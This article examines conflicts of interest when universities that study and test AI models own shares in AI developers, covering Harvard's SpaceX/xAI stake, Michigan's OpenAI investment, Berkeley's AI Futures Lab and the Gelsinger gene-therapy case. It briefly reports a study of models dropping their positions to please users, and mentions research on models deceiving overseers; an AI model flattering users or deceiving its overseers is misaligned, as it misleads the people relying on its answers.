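# Conflicts of interest when universities study AI risk and invest in AI companies

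## What the conflict is

Universities do much of the public research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), test the models that companies sell, and advise governments on regulation. Many of them also own shares in AI companies or receive money from them. Blonigen (2026) reported in *Harvard Cuts SpaceX, Nvidia Stakes by a Third, Bulks Up on Gold* that Harvard's endowment, the pool of invested gifts that supports the university, held nearly $1.3 billion of shares in SpaceX and a smaller stake in Alphabet on 30 September 2026. SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and Alphabet owns Google, which makes the Gemini models. When a Harvard computer scientist tests Grok or Gemini for dangerous behaviour, the scientist's employer owns part of the company that made the model.

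This is a conflict of interest even if the shares have never affected anyone's results. Researchers sometimes take offence at the term because it sounds like an accusation. In its technical sense, it describes the position a person or institution is in, whether or not they acted improperly.

### Primary and secondary interests

The standard vocabulary comes from medicine, where the question arose decades earlier over money from drug companies. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson did much to shape this vocabulary in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), and a 2009 report by a committee of the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies, drew on his work. The report's chapter on definitions, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, describes a conflict of interest as a situation that creates a risk that a secondary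 interest will unduly sway a professional's judgement about a primary one.

The primary interest is whatever the professional role exists to serve. For a doctor it is the welfare of patients, and for a researcher it is sound, honestly reported research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or colleagues. Most are legitimate, and the committee objected to them only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Conflict of interest rules concentrate on money because officials can count and compare it, which makes it easier to regulate fairly. The committee did not think money was more corrupting than ambition. This matters for AI because a researcher who has built a reputation on warnings about the technology, or on enthusiasm for it, has a secondary interest in being proved right that no disclosure form covers.

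Bias is a lean in one direction in what someone studies, finds or recommends. Showing it requires comparing results, for example those of funded and unfunded researchers. Misconduct is a deliberate breach, such as inventing data. A conflict does not always lead to bias, and even people with no financial ties can be badly biased. In *Topics*, the Online Ethics Center lists points where bias can enter unintentionally: the choice of approach, the enrolment of subjects, judgements about ambiguous data, the reading of instruments and the choice of statistics. It considers unintentional bias potentially a more serious threat than misconduct because people do not know that it has changed their behaviour.

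People with conflicts often reply that others should judge their record, or the work itself, and ignore their finances. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish a motive from the record, because research consists of many small decisions with several plausible reasons behind each, and that a serious attempt would mean prying into private lives. Most readers lack the skill to judge the work, and those who have it may finish only after the harm has occurred. Many research decisions are also close calls, and whether a reader accepts them depends on whether the person making them seems trustworthy. These answers justify rules about conflicts, but not dismissing a paper because its author has one. The size of the risk depends on the sum, the closeness of the tie and how much discretion the person has, and the committee treated the word "undue" as a matter of judgement in context.

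### Conflicts of people and conflicts of institutions

An individual conflict arises from the researcher's own finances. The *Report on Individual and Institutional Financial Conflict of Interest* (2001), from the Association of American Universities, a group of leading research universities, defined it as one in which financial considerations may compromise an investigator's professional judgement, or appear to. The Association's task force thought money might affect whom a laboratory hires, what it buys and which results it shares, as well as its data. The Institute of Medicine's committee objected to the word "appear" in such policies. Outsiders cannot see motives, so every conflict is partly a matter of appearances, and a policy that separates "perceived" conflicts from "actual" ones implies that a conflict becomes real only once somebody has given in to it.

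The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) describes an institutional conflict as one in which an institution's "own financial interests or those of its senior officials" create a risk of undue influence on decisions about its primary interests. At a university, this can happen when campus research may affect the value of the university's patents or shares, or when a company offers to endow a professorship. A dean's large personal holding in a company can also create an institutional conflict, because the dean may assign laboratory space or promotions in ways that suit that company.

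The committee's cases include the death of Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, in a gene therapy trial at a University of Pennsylvania institute in 1999. The institute's director had founded Genovo, a company that paid for part of the institute's work, and both the director and the university held shares in it. Investigators found serious lapses in how the trial was run. Nobody has shown that the money caused them, but the case became a standard argument for rules on institutional conflicts because, after a death, the university could not easily persuade anyone that the money had been irrelevant.

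Harvard's position is much less serious, and whether it counts as a conflict depends on the definition. Under the Association of American Universities' wording, the company in which the university has an interest must have a financial interest in a faculty research project. Alphabet has a financial interest in a published safety test of Gemini if customers or regulators will read the results, but hardly any in a paper on the general mathematics of neural networks, although Harvard's shares are the same in both cases.

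### How an endowment reaches the budget

A university's endowment is the pool of gifts it has invested. If a donor gives $5 million for a professorship, the university invests the money with thousands of other gifts and spends a few per cent of its value each year, so that the gift can pay for the post indefinitely. Donors usually name a purpose, so a president cannot simply draw on the pool when money is short. Harvard University says that over 80 per cent of its endowment is restricted in this way.

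Professional investors run the large endowments, usually with some separation from the academic side. Harvard's investors, for example, work for a separate body, Harvard Management Company. They buy some shares directly and give other money to outside managers, including venture funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares in young private companies. Lorin (2026), in *Harvard fund discloses $2.2 billion stake in Musk’s SpaceX*, traced university endowments' SpaceX gains to investments through venture capital firms, some of them more than a decade old. SpaceX built rockets then and had no AI business. So a university can become part-owner of an AI developer even if no one on campus or in the investment office decided that it should.

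Each year the university's governing board sets the endowment's payout, commonly with a formula that averages the endowment's value over several years so that market gains and losses affect the payout gradually. Harvard's endowment returned about 27 per cent in the year to June 2026 and reached nearly $68 billion (Blonigen and Lee, 2026, *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return*). It paid out $2.6 billion, nearly 40 per cent of the university's operating revenue of $6.7 billion. Harvard also reported a deficit of $78.7 million that year in the unrestricted funds that pay for general operations, and its workforce shrank.

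If damaging findings about Grok cut SpaceX's share price by a tenth, Harvard's listed holding of $1.3 billion would lose $130 million in value. At a payout of about 4 per cent, the university's budget would eventually lose roughly $5 million a year, less than a tenth of one per cent of revenue. No laboratory would notice that loss, and a single paper would seldom move a share price that far. The endowment is therefore a weak incentive for most researchers, if they even know what it holds.

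Some of the sums are larger. The Next Web reported that the University of Michigan's $20 million stake in OpenAI has a target redemption value of $2 billion, more than a tenth of the university's whole endowment, which Fortune (2023) put at $17.9 billion. The incentive is also stronger for senior leaders. The Institute of Medicine's committee pointed out that a chief executive's reputation and tenure can depend on the institution's financial health, so the people best placed to question a profitable tie have the most reason not to.

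### What outsiders want from universities

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. It includes work on whether a model can deceive the people who oversee it and on what happens when companies race to develop AI. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy presented one study of such a race as useful to policymakers who want innovation without potentially catastrophic risks, in *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe*. (Artificial general intelligence means AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work.) An owner of AI shares has an interest in what those policymakers decide, because limits on the race could also limit profits.

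AI evaluation tests particular models for abilities, reliability or dangerous behaviour. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues at Arizona State University and Loyola University Chicago studied models that abandon an initial position merely because the user says they prefer another. They collected 290,460 labelled responses from 17 models across 12 areas of everyday advice. The rate of these reversals ranged from 5 to 56 per cent across models, and was lower in more capable models.

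A customer choosing between two products would like to know the result but has no practical way of repeating the work. The customer also cannot easily check decisions such as which models to include, which areas of advice to cover, and what counts as a reversal. Another careful team might decide differently and get a different ranking. Conflict of interest rules are meant to protect this kind of discretion, and a company that tests its own model makes these decisions while it has a product to sell.

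Academics advise governments on policy through testimony, committee work and comments on draft laws. An adviser has more discretion than a tester, because advice combines evidence with judgements about how much risk is acceptable and who should bear the cost. Officials often consult academics because they lack the expertise to check company claims themselves. If an academic has a stake in those companies, officials may hear the industry's view twice and mistake it for two independent opinions.

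### Owning, being paid, and private ties

A university can have financial ties to an AI company in three main ways. The university may own part of the company, through its endowment or through shares it took in a spinout, a company formed to commercialise work done on campus. The company may give the university a gift for an institute, a research grant or contract, or free computing time. Researchers may also have their own ties, such as shares, consulting fees or a part-time job at the company.

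Ownership and payment create different incentives. A shareholder gains when the company does well, for whatever reason, and the company usually cannot withhold that gain. Alphabet, for example, cannot take back Harvard's shares because it dislikes a Harvard paper. A shareholder also does not always benefit from silence about a model's faults, since finding them early may cost the company less than a scandal later. A diversified endowment may own shares in a competitor too, so a test result that hurts one holding can help another. The financial interest is clearest when a question affects the whole industry, such as whether to require strict licensing of AI models, because the value of all the holdings is then likely to move together.

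A laboratory that has hired doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers on a company's grant needs another grant when that one ends. The company can decline to renew without giving a reason, so the laboratory may soften a conclusion or avoid a topic even if nobody at the company has asked it to. Grantees also know who funds them, while a professor may well not know which shares the endowment holds. A grant of half a million dollars can therefore influence a particular piece of research more than an endowment stake of a billion dollars.

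OpenAI has tried to address the conflict of interest in its grants for research on teenagers. According to *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a post on the blog SmarterArticles, the company offered $5 million in September 2026, in awards of up to $1 million, for studies of how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17. It had announced ChatGPT for Teens three weeks earlier. Reviewers are to score proposals partly on "independence and credibility", meaning the ability to produce trustworthy findings whether or not they favour AI providers. This gives applicants a reason to design an honest study, but OpenAI still decides which questions to fund and whether to offer a second round.

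Personal financial ties can create a conflict in either way, but the money goes to the researcher. A researcher who owns shares gains when the company's value rises, and one who earns consulting fees depends on the company's continuing goodwill. A sum that is trivial for a university may be large for a household, though the Institute of Medicine's committee cited social science research suggesting that even small gifts can influence decisions.

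### Why universities accept the ties

The main argument for owning AI shares is that the returns help fund a university's work. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard’s Endowment, Donations Rise—but the University Runs a Deficit* reports that endowment distributions are by far Harvard's largest source of operating revenue. When a federal tax on endowments rose, Higher Ed Dive quoted the university's finance chief as saying that the money paid in tax would no longer be available for "financial aid, research, and teaching". In the 2026 financial year, Stanford's endowment returned 31.7 per cent and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's 10.3 per cent, according to Institutional Investor's *Elite Universities Boast Double-Digit Returns, But the Gains Aren’t Spread Equally*. On an endowment of $29 billion, that gap is worth about $6 billion in one year. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap is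 due to AI, but Harvard's investors clearly value their connection to the industry. Their chief executive wrote that opening an office in San Francisco had "aligned well with the extraordinary progress in artificial intelligence". An investment office that avoided AI companies would have to justify any loss of returns to students on financial aid.

Company funding gives universities resources they may be unable to get elsewhere. Training or closely studying a large model takes computing power beyond most academic budgets, and some safety questions require access to a model's internal workings, which only its developer can grant. Public funding has also become less dependable. Harvard lost $116 million in revenue in the last months of its 2025 financial year, when the federal government terminated grants and suspended payments, although a court later reversed most of these actions. A researcher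 who turns down a company's grant may have no public grant to apply for, and the study may not happen.

Universities also regard work with industry as part of their job. The Association of American Universities, in *Conflicts of Interest*, encourages scientists to consult, to develop products with companies and to found their own, and says this brings discoveries to market faster. Its 2001 task force concluded that problems usually come from a university's failure to manage a conflict, and rarely from the conflict itself. The Institute of Medicine's committee accepted most of this but warned that, because investment gains and gifts often do support good research and teaching, a university may never examine the cases in which the money does more harm than good.

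## AI company shares in university endowments

An endowment can acquire shares in an AI company in five ways. These differ in who chose the company and whether anyone at the university could have refused the shares, which affects how responsible the university is for the tie. The size of the financial interest does not depend on how the endowment acquired the shares.

### How the shares arrive

In a direct investment, the university's investment office decides whether to invest in a particular company and buys the stake from that company. The University of Michigan's stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the leading example in AI.

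More often, a university commits money to a venture fund and the fund's managers pick the companies. In 2023 Michigan's investment office asked the regents, who govern the university, to approve up to $15 million for Air Street Capital II, a London-based fund that invests in young companies using AI. *Alternative Asset Commitment* (University of Michigan, 2023) bases the case for the fund on its founder's technical expertise and contacts. The regents had no vote on the companies the founder would later choose.

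Under a policy dating from 1994, the University of Michigan's investment office can commit money to a new fund without a vote by the regents if they have already approved the manager and the strategy and core staff stay the same. The office tells the regents afterwards. In March 2024 it committed $68 million this way to three funds run by Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that backs start-ups at their earliest stage (University of Michigan, 2024). Investors in a fund normally have to pay when the managers ask, whatever the managers want to buy. Some investors negotiate exemptions for industries they object to, such as tobacco, but an exemption for AI would now exclude much of what a technology fund buys.

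When a company in a private fund's portfolio lists on the stock market, the fund's managers may sell the shares and pass on the cash, or they may give the shares to the fund's investors. A university that receives shares this way owns part of a company it never selected, but it can sell them, so keeping them is its own decision. Lorin reported that Harvard's SpaceX holding may combine shares it owned directly with shares that private funds distributed. Harvard's investment arm would not comment on individual investments.

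When an endowment owns an index fund, the index provider's rules determine which companies it holds through that fund. Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia are among the largest companies in any broad index of American shares, so a university can own all three without its investment office considering AI. It can avoid them only by selling the fund or switching to a version that excludes them.

Universities usually get shares in a spinout in exchange for licensing an invention to it rather than for cash. Stanford acquired its Google shares this way. The university's technology transfer office, which manages patents from campus research, agrees to each deal and could ask for royalties instead. The founders are often current or former staff, so the company has much closer ties to particular laboratories than an endowment holding usually does. A university may also invest money in a spinout, as the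 University of California did in LMArena, which ranks AI models and grew out of a Berkeley research project.

### Michigan, OpenAI and Sam Altman

Michigan's investment in OpenAI drew wide attention in May 2026, during the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a for-profit company. One exhibit listed early investors, including Michigan, with an investment of $20 million and a "target redemption amount" of $2 billion. According to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*, the venture firm Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation each invested $50 million in the same round, which came before Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in 2019.

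The $2 billion that many headlines reported as the stake's value is a redemption amount, the sum a company pays under a contract to pay off an investor's interest. The parties can set this amount years in advance, and the investor may never receive it if the company does not earn enough. It is different from the stake's market value, which is what a buyer would pay for it today.

The $2 billion is exactly 100 times what Michigan invested. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that its first investors could earn at most 100 times their money. The figure was therefore most likely a cap on Michigan's return, set at the outset, and not an estimate of the stake's value, though this is an inference because the full terms are not public. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and, according to The Next Web, early investors' positions became equity in the new company. If the cap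 disappeared with the old structure, Michigan's stake could be worth more or less than $2 billion, depending on how many shares it received. The EDU Ledger's *Universities Are Betting Big on AI* also warned that the number could turn out to be a placeholder.

Microsoft's "target" in the same trial was also not a price but a return on its investment. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), the company aimed in its early 2023 planning documents for $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion.

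Press accounts disagree about the early history. The Next Web described Michigan's money as close to a nonprofit contribution that became a claim on profits only with the 2025 conversion. That is hard to reconcile with the exhibit, which gives Michigan a redemption amount, because a donor would not have one. The investment was public before the trial. Mathews (2023), *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan*, reported in Fortune that the endowment had invested directly in OpenAI and also in OpenAI's own venture fund. The article drew on public filings and on documents that Fortune obtained through a freedom of information request. The trial added the amount invested and the target redemption amount.

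These reports also differ on the size of Michigan's endowment. The Next Web and The EDU Ledger give $17.9 billion for the end of the 2025 financial year, but Mathews used the same number in December 2023, so it is probably out of date. The Miami Herald's *University of Michigan endowment to reportedly get $2 billion richer* gives $20 billion, and a less authoritative article, *Hail to the Victors*, gives $21.2 billion. A $2 billion stake would be 9 to 11 per cent of the endowment on these figures.

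The Miami Herald also wrote of "an additional $2 billion", which probably overstates the gain to come. Michigan already carries its private holdings at estimated values, so some of the increase should be in the total by now. Those estimates lag by months, though. The University of Michigan's *Monthly Investment Report* (2026) values the private holdings for 31 May 2026 at their December 2025 prices, adjusted for money paid in and out.

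The University of Michigan has committed far more money to the funds of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, than it put into OpenAI. In January 2019 it committed up to $100 million to Hydrazine Capital II, a fund run by Altman's personal venture firm. Part of the money bought out an existing investor's interest, and the rest was for later investments. The university's *Alternative Asset Commitments* (2019) reported the commitment to the regents that June, for information and not for a vote. The investment office treated it as a follow-on because Hydrazine's managers were principals of Y Combinator, an existing Michigan manager that Altman had led. The notice did not name Altman and described the fund only as an investor in early-stage technology companies.

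Mathews found that Michigan's endowment invested $105 million in one Hydrazine fund and, in 2023, $75 million in Hydrazine's fourth fund, where it was the only outside investor. The endowment had also put $18.7 million into Apollo Projects, an investment vehicle that Altman set up with his brothers. Her review found that the endowment rarely gives any single venture fund more than $50 million. The Next Web later reported that a $75 million commitment from 2023 had grown to $180 million by 2024, but $180 million is more probably the sum of the two Hydrazine investments, the larger of which dates to 2019.

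Michigan's investment in Hydrazine gives the university a continuing business relationship with OpenAI's chief executive, although it is not a stake in OpenAI and the focus of Hydrazine's fourth fund is not public. An investment official at Michigan told Mathews, "We have a longstanding relationship with Sam and Hydrazine IV." A fund manager with many willing investors can leave one of them out of the next fund, so the university depends on him somewhat as a grant recipient depends on a funder. This dependence affects the investment office rather than a laboratory, and nobody has shown that it changed any research at Michigan.

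Michigan now also has a local reason to be interested in OpenAI. The Miami Herald reported that OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital planned a data centre costing over $7 billion on farmland outside Ann Arbor. Related Digital is a developer with ties to the Michigan donor Stephen Ross.

Frank Fernandez, who studies education policy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, saw the OpenAI investment as part of a longer trend. According to UW–Madison's summary of his remarks, endowment managers moved over decades into riskier assets with higher potential returns, as state support fell and the public expected world-class research from universities. The University of Michigan (2024) set a more cautious-sounding goal for its investment pool, a "predictable and stable stream of distributions" for more than 12,000 separate endowments. Risky investments are compatible with that goal if they are small,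 and the $20 million was about a tenth of one per cent of Michigan's endowment, but the conflict of interest grew because the investment succeeded.

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX absorbed Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, so universities that held SpaceX shares came to own part of an AI developer without buying any new shares. Small shareholders normally cannot block a merger. Press reports at the time valued SpaceX at about $1 trillion and xAI at about $250 billion, so AI would be roughly a fifth of the combined company. By that measure, about $440 million of the $2.21 billion stake that Harvard held on 30 June was in AI. This estimate is rough because the company's shares have a single price, with no separate market value for the AI business.

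The same merger affected several other universities. Lorin reported that the University of California's investment arm held about $1 billion in SpaceX shares after the company listed in June 2026, and that the University of North Carolina and Washington University in St. Louis had also profited. Boston University's *SpaceX Bets That Boosted Endowment Returns Now Dominate Funds* (2026) adds the University of Connecticut to the list.

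The University of Colorado has published more detail than most universities. Toledo reported in *SpaceX Exposure Drives University of Colorado's 20.34% Fiscal Year Return* that the university's foundation first invested $150,000 in SpaceX in 2009 and put in $4.2 million over time, partly through smaller funds. By the summer of 2026 the holding was worth $289 million, or 8.2 per cent of a $3.5 billion endowment. The foundation could not sell all of it immediately, because lockup provisions stop early investors from selling for a set period after a listing. It warned donors that changes in the share price could affect the reported value of the whole endowment.

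Outsiders learned of some of these stakes only because SpaceX listed. Harvard's quarterly 13F filing covers shares that trade on US exchanges. When SpaceX appeared on it, the total rose by 135 per cent in one quarter, to $4.26 billion, according to The Standard's *Harvard University's investment arm unveils US$2.2 billion stakes in SpaceX*. Most of that increase came from shares Harvard already held.

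Since the listing, universities have had a real choice about whether to keep the shares. Harvard sold about a third of its SpaceX shares between July and September, but its other trades suggest that concern about AI is an unlikely motive. Blonigen reported that Harvard also cut its holdings in Alphabet by 62 per cent and in Microsoft and the AI chip company Cerebras by more than 40 per cent each, but nearly doubled its stake in Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes most advanced AI chips, and bought into the chip designer Advanced Micro Devices. Ordinary portfolio management would explain all of these trades.

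### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026. By early December, no university had publicly said it was a shareholder, and published reports have not named one. Hornstein wrote in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest public pension plans stood to gain.

At least one university very likely owns Anthropic shares. Companies now raise very large sums before they list. Philip Zecher, the investment chief of Michigan State University, cited this change in Institutional Investor's *Investors See the Trillion-Dollar IPO as an Outlier, Not the Norm* as the reason listings are getting bigger. Private funds therefore hold much of the early ownership, and endowments invest heavily in these funds. Harvard Management Company's *Message from the Chief Executive Officer* reported that 24 per cent of the endowment was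 in venture capital and growth-stage venture in June 2025. That is about $13.7 billion, more than three times the value of the listed US shares Harvard disclosed a year later.

If a fund has passed Anthropic shares to a large endowment that still holds them on 31 December 2026, the shares should appear in the endowment's filing, due by mid-February 2027. A lockup could delay their appearance by months. Shares that a venture fund still holds will not appear in a university's filing.

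### How large a stake has to be to matter

Harvard, for example, has a holding in SpaceX. Its endowment was worth $68 billion on 30 June 2026, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy* (2026). Harvard Management Company puts the long-run payout at about 5 per cent a year.

| | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX stake | $2.21 billion | about $1.3 billion |
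| Share of a $68 billion endowment | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Yearly budget money at a 5% payout | $110 million | $65 million |
| Loss in value if the share price halves | $1.1 billion | $650 million |
| Yearly budget money lost | $55 million | about $33 million |

The June column uses stake and endowment values from the same day. The September column's 1.9 per cent is approximate because it divides a newer stake by the June endowment, as Harvard publishes the endowment's value only once a year. The budget figures also use a higher payout rate than Harvard's actual one. Harvard distributed $2.6 billion, or 3.8 per cent of the June value, because payouts lag behind after a strong year. At that rate, the budget figures would be about a quarter lower.

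A 50 per cent fall is an assumption, but the shares have already fallen by about 18 per cent. Harvard's June figures imply a price of about $171, and the shares closed at $140 on 14 August. On paper, the June holding would have lost $400 million in about six weeks.

If the share price halved from its September level, Harvard would eventually have about $33 million a year less to spend, or 0.5 per cent of its revenue. A federal endowment tax will cost it roughly nine times as much each year. The investment loss would be spread over about 15,000 funds, but it would still matter to a dean. Blonigen and Lee reported that Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences eliminated 165 positions in the summer of 2026 in changes that could save about $20 million a year.

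A stake's share of the endowment is a poor guide to this kind of pressure, because universities depend on their endowments to very different degrees. Michigan's OpenAI stake, if valued at $2 billion, would be about a tenth of its endowment, three times SpaceX's share of Harvard's endowment on 30 June. At the same 5 per cent payout, it would provide $100 million a year, or only 0.6 per cent of Michigan's $15.6 billion operating budget. Harvard's smaller stake provided 1.6 per cent of revenue. A university funded mainly by tuition, hospitals and state money can hold a very large AI stake whose fall in value would have little effect on its departments.

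A stake that makes up a tenth of the endowment is, however, large enough to matter to the investment office and the people who run the university. If it loses half its value, the endowment's annual return falls by five percentage points. Colorado's foundation, with 8.2 per cent of its investments in one company, thought the risk serious enough to explain to donors.

For questions that affect the whole industry, a university's combined holdings in AI matter more than its shares in a single company. Harvard's September filing also included about $616 million in Taiwan Semiconductor, $198 million in Advanced Micro Devices and $118 million in Nvidia. Adding these to its SpaceX shares gives more than $2.2 billion, or about 3.3 per cent of the endowment, before counting Alphabet, Microsoft and Cerebras. This total overstates Harvard's exposure to AI in one respect, because much of SpaceX's value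 still comes from rockets and satellites. But it leaves out everything in Harvard's venture funds, which could be worth far more. Outsiders cannot work out from public figures how much Harvard would lose from strict limits on AI development.

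## The separation between investment offices and researchers

Universities usually answer questions about their AI holdings by pointing out that investment staff do not direct research and faculty members do not choose investments. Most faculty members also do not know what the endowment holds, so they cannot favour those holdings. If all this is true, a computer scientist who tests Grok at a university with SpaceX shares works under much the same conditions as one at a university without them.

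The Association of American Universities called these arrangements firewalls in its 2001 report. It said the shares must belong to the general endowment, under the usual investment policies and with no special conditions, and the committee that oversees them must have no control over academic programmes. Firewalls of some kind are common. The Institute of Medicine cited a survey of medical schools and teaching hospitals in which 94 per cent of respondents had separated responsibility for research from responsibility for investments, but only 61 per cent had separated research from the licensing of inventions.

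Stanford has one of the stricter separations, described in its *Institutional Conflict of Interest in Research Involving Human Subjects*. Stanford Management Company, which invests the endowment, does not buy shares in individual companies. It gives money to outside fund managers, who decide what to buy and sell, and its only guidance to them on particular shares is a list of prohibited ones. The separation also keeps investors from learning about unpublished research.

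Michigan's stake in OpenAI fits this model badly. The university's own investment office chose the company, so Michigan cannot attribute the choice to an outside manager. The regents vote on many of the office's new commitments and also govern the whole university, which is hard to reconcile with the Association's condition about oversight. Researchers' ignorance of their university's investments also offers less protection than it once did. Harvard's largest listed holdings appear in a public filing every quarter, and anyone at Michigan who followed the news in May 2026 knows about the OpenAI stake.

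### How influence could still pass

A firewall can stop an investment officer from telling a professor what to write, but the university's investments could still influence research in other ways. The evidence for these varies widely in strength.

A university president is responsible for both the budget and the research, so the separation ends at the president's office. For a stake in an AI company to influence research through the president, the president would have to know about the stake, notice that some work threatened it, and care enough to act. That is unlikely over one paper, but more likely for larger decisions, such as whether to found an institute that will argue for strict limits on AI. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought leaders could easily justify such decisions to themselves, because the money goes to the institution.

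A medical case involving gifts and fees suggests how someone inside a university might make this argument. *Institutional Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of an Institute of Medicine report, describes a chair of psychiatry at Emory University who resigned the position in 2008 after congressional investigators reported that he had not disclosed substantial payments from drug companies. In a letter to a university official, he pointed out that his company ties had brought Emory career awards, an endowed chair and other gifts. He seems to have expected the argument to matter, but the letter doesn't show that it did.

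Deans and heads of department decide who gets a post, a laboratory, doctoral students or help from the press office. They rarely have to explain these decisions fully, and can easily blame a slightly worse laboratory or a missing press release on a tight budget. A dean would have to connect a researcher's work with the university's investments, and let that affect an important decision such as tenure, for those investments to influence research in this way. The Institute of Medicine's example of a dean who favours a company was hypothetical. Stanford's policy defines "institutional leaders" by these same powers over jobs, salaries, space and students, and gives researchers a "safe haven", a senior person without the conflict to whom they can take concerns. Stanford must have considered such pressure plausible, but the policy is not evidence that anyone has applied it. A researcher who lost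 space for this reason could hardly prove it, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen.

Researchers may also hold back even if no leader does anything. They would need to know about the stake, believe that the university's leaders care about it, and think that displeasing them could hurt their careers. A postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract is more likely to think so than a tenured professor. This is the hardest kind of influence to detect, because the result may be a study that nobody started. At a Harvard Law School symposium in 2012, the pathologist David Korn asked how universities' financial interests shape their "very culture and ethos". Harvard Law School's *Institutional Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Universities* (2013) includes the question but no measurements to answer it. Three years before the symposium, the Institute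 of Medicine's committee had looked for systematic research on institutional conflicts and found none. One possible test is to compare the AI topics that Michigan's researchers chose before and after May 2026 with those at a similar university that has no known stake, although a small effect would be difficult to separate from ordinary changes in which topics are popular.

The best-documented cases involve officials with their own financial interests. The firewall does not help in these cases, because the person who holds the shares also makes the decisions. In 2005 reporters revealed that the Cleveland Clinic and its chief executive had undisclosed interests in a company whose heart surgery device the clinic used and its surgeons promoted. Patients had not been told, and the clinic's board then adopted new rules. In medicine, a survey cited by the Institute of Medicine found that 27 per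 cent of department chairs consulted for companies and 11 per cent sat on company boards. There is no comparable figure for computer science. A dean of engineering who advises an AI company for a fee would create a more direct conflict than a large endowment stake, even if the fee were worth far less.

### The AI Futures Lab at Berkeley

Some universities want their investors and researchers to work more closely together. On 22 May 2025 the University of California's investment arm and the Berkeley Institute for Data Science announced the AI Futures Lab. Its founders are Jagdeep Singh Bachher, the university's chief investment officer, and two Berkeley professors, the statistician Fernando Pérez and the roboticist Ken Goldberg. The announcement, *Visionary partnership between UC Investments and Berkeley Institute for Data Science*, describes about 5,000 square feet of space a block from campus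 for research collaborations, workshops and open-source software. The lab is also meant to incubate new companies. The investment office hopes that direct relationships with faculty will inform its thinking and "surface new investment opportunities", and the university called this a pioneering model for investment offices.

There is a reasonable case for the lab. Berkeley's research produces companies that outside venture funds profit from, and an investment office with ties to the researchers can invest earlier and keep more of the gain for the university's students, staff and retirees. The researchers get space, computing tools and contacts. The arrangement is also public, unlike a private conversation between a professor and a fund manager. The Berkeley Institute for Data Science's *AI Futures Lab* describes a mailing list that anyone can ask to join for news of events at the space.

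The objection to it is that the university can no longer defend the people who take part by saying that its investment office and researchers are separate. A professor who recommends a company to the investment office knows what the office may own and has some reason to want the company to succeed. The same office held about $1 billion in SpaceX after the company listed, so a researcher who tests Grok while working in the lab would be the guest of a shareholder in the company that makes it. An investment officer could also learn at a workshop that a listed company's model had a serious unpublished flaw, and would be in an awkward legal and ethical position if the office then sold its shares in that company.

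When a Stanford school or department has its own venture fund, by contrast, the university requires that whoever selects the shares is not an employee and acts "without influence, information or advice from any University employee". The Berkeley announcement includes no comparable rule and does not explain how the lab will handle conflicts, although the University of California's general policies still apply to its staff. A series of talks at the lab would create little risk, but regular discussions about which companies to back would create much more. There is no public evidence that the lab has affected any research. It could easily reduce the risk by keeping people who evaluate commercial models out of investment discussions and by publishing a list of the companies that the investment office finds through the lab.

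### The Gelsinger case

Universities long relied on trust to handle conflicts. At the Harvard symposium, Korn read from Stanford's 1967 faculty handbook, which assumed that staff would put the university first. According to the handbook, no code was necessary if that assumption was right, and if it was wrong, "then none will suffice". US federal agencies introduced rules on researchers' own interests in 1995 but deliberately left out the interests of institutions. Federal auditors began to question those interests later in the decade, before Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999.

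Gelsinger had a mild form of a rare genetic disorder that stops the liver from processing ammonia properly, which he controlled with diet and drugs. He joined the University of Pennsylvania's trial to help others. The trial tested only the safety of a gene therapy, and the researchers did not expect participants to benefit. On 13 September 1999 he received an infusion of a modified virus carrying a working gene. He died four days later from a massive immune reaction.

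Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* details the financial ties. Genovo had rights to market the discoveries of James Wilson, who co-founded the company and directed the university's gene therapy institute. Wilson and his family held 30 per cent of Genovo, and the university held 3.2 per cent. By 1999 the company was giving the institute more than $4 million a year. (The National Academies' chapter gives the figure as $25 million, but that is probably the institute's whole annual budget.) When another company agreed to buy Genovo in August 2000, Wilson received shares worth about $13.5 million and the university received shares worth about $1.4 million.

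In December 1994, Penn's technology transfer office asked a conflict of interest committee to review Wilson's role, and members worried that his position could affect how the medical school allocated resources. Draft minutes from a February 1995 meeting included the question of how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final version did not. To manage the conflict, the committee recommended that Wilson's shares carry no votes and that he stay off Genovo's scientific advisory board. These measures limited Wilson's control of the company but did not address the shares held by the university, which the committee was part of.

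The trial's consent form mentioned the financial interests of Wilson, Genovo and the university, which was highly unusual at the time, but only in one sentence that did not describe the interests or give their size. In January 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration shut down all of the institute's clinical trials. The family sued that September and settled within two months.

The size of Penn's stake matters for the comparison with AI. The $1.4 million stake was trivial for the university, but it damaged Penn's credibility because the company's main prospects depended on research at the institute. Harvard's stake in SpaceX is about a thousand times larger, but no Harvard laboratory is nearly as important to SpaceX. The rules that followed the case focused on ties like Penn's, which is one reason they deal poorly with endowments.

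### What the reports recommended

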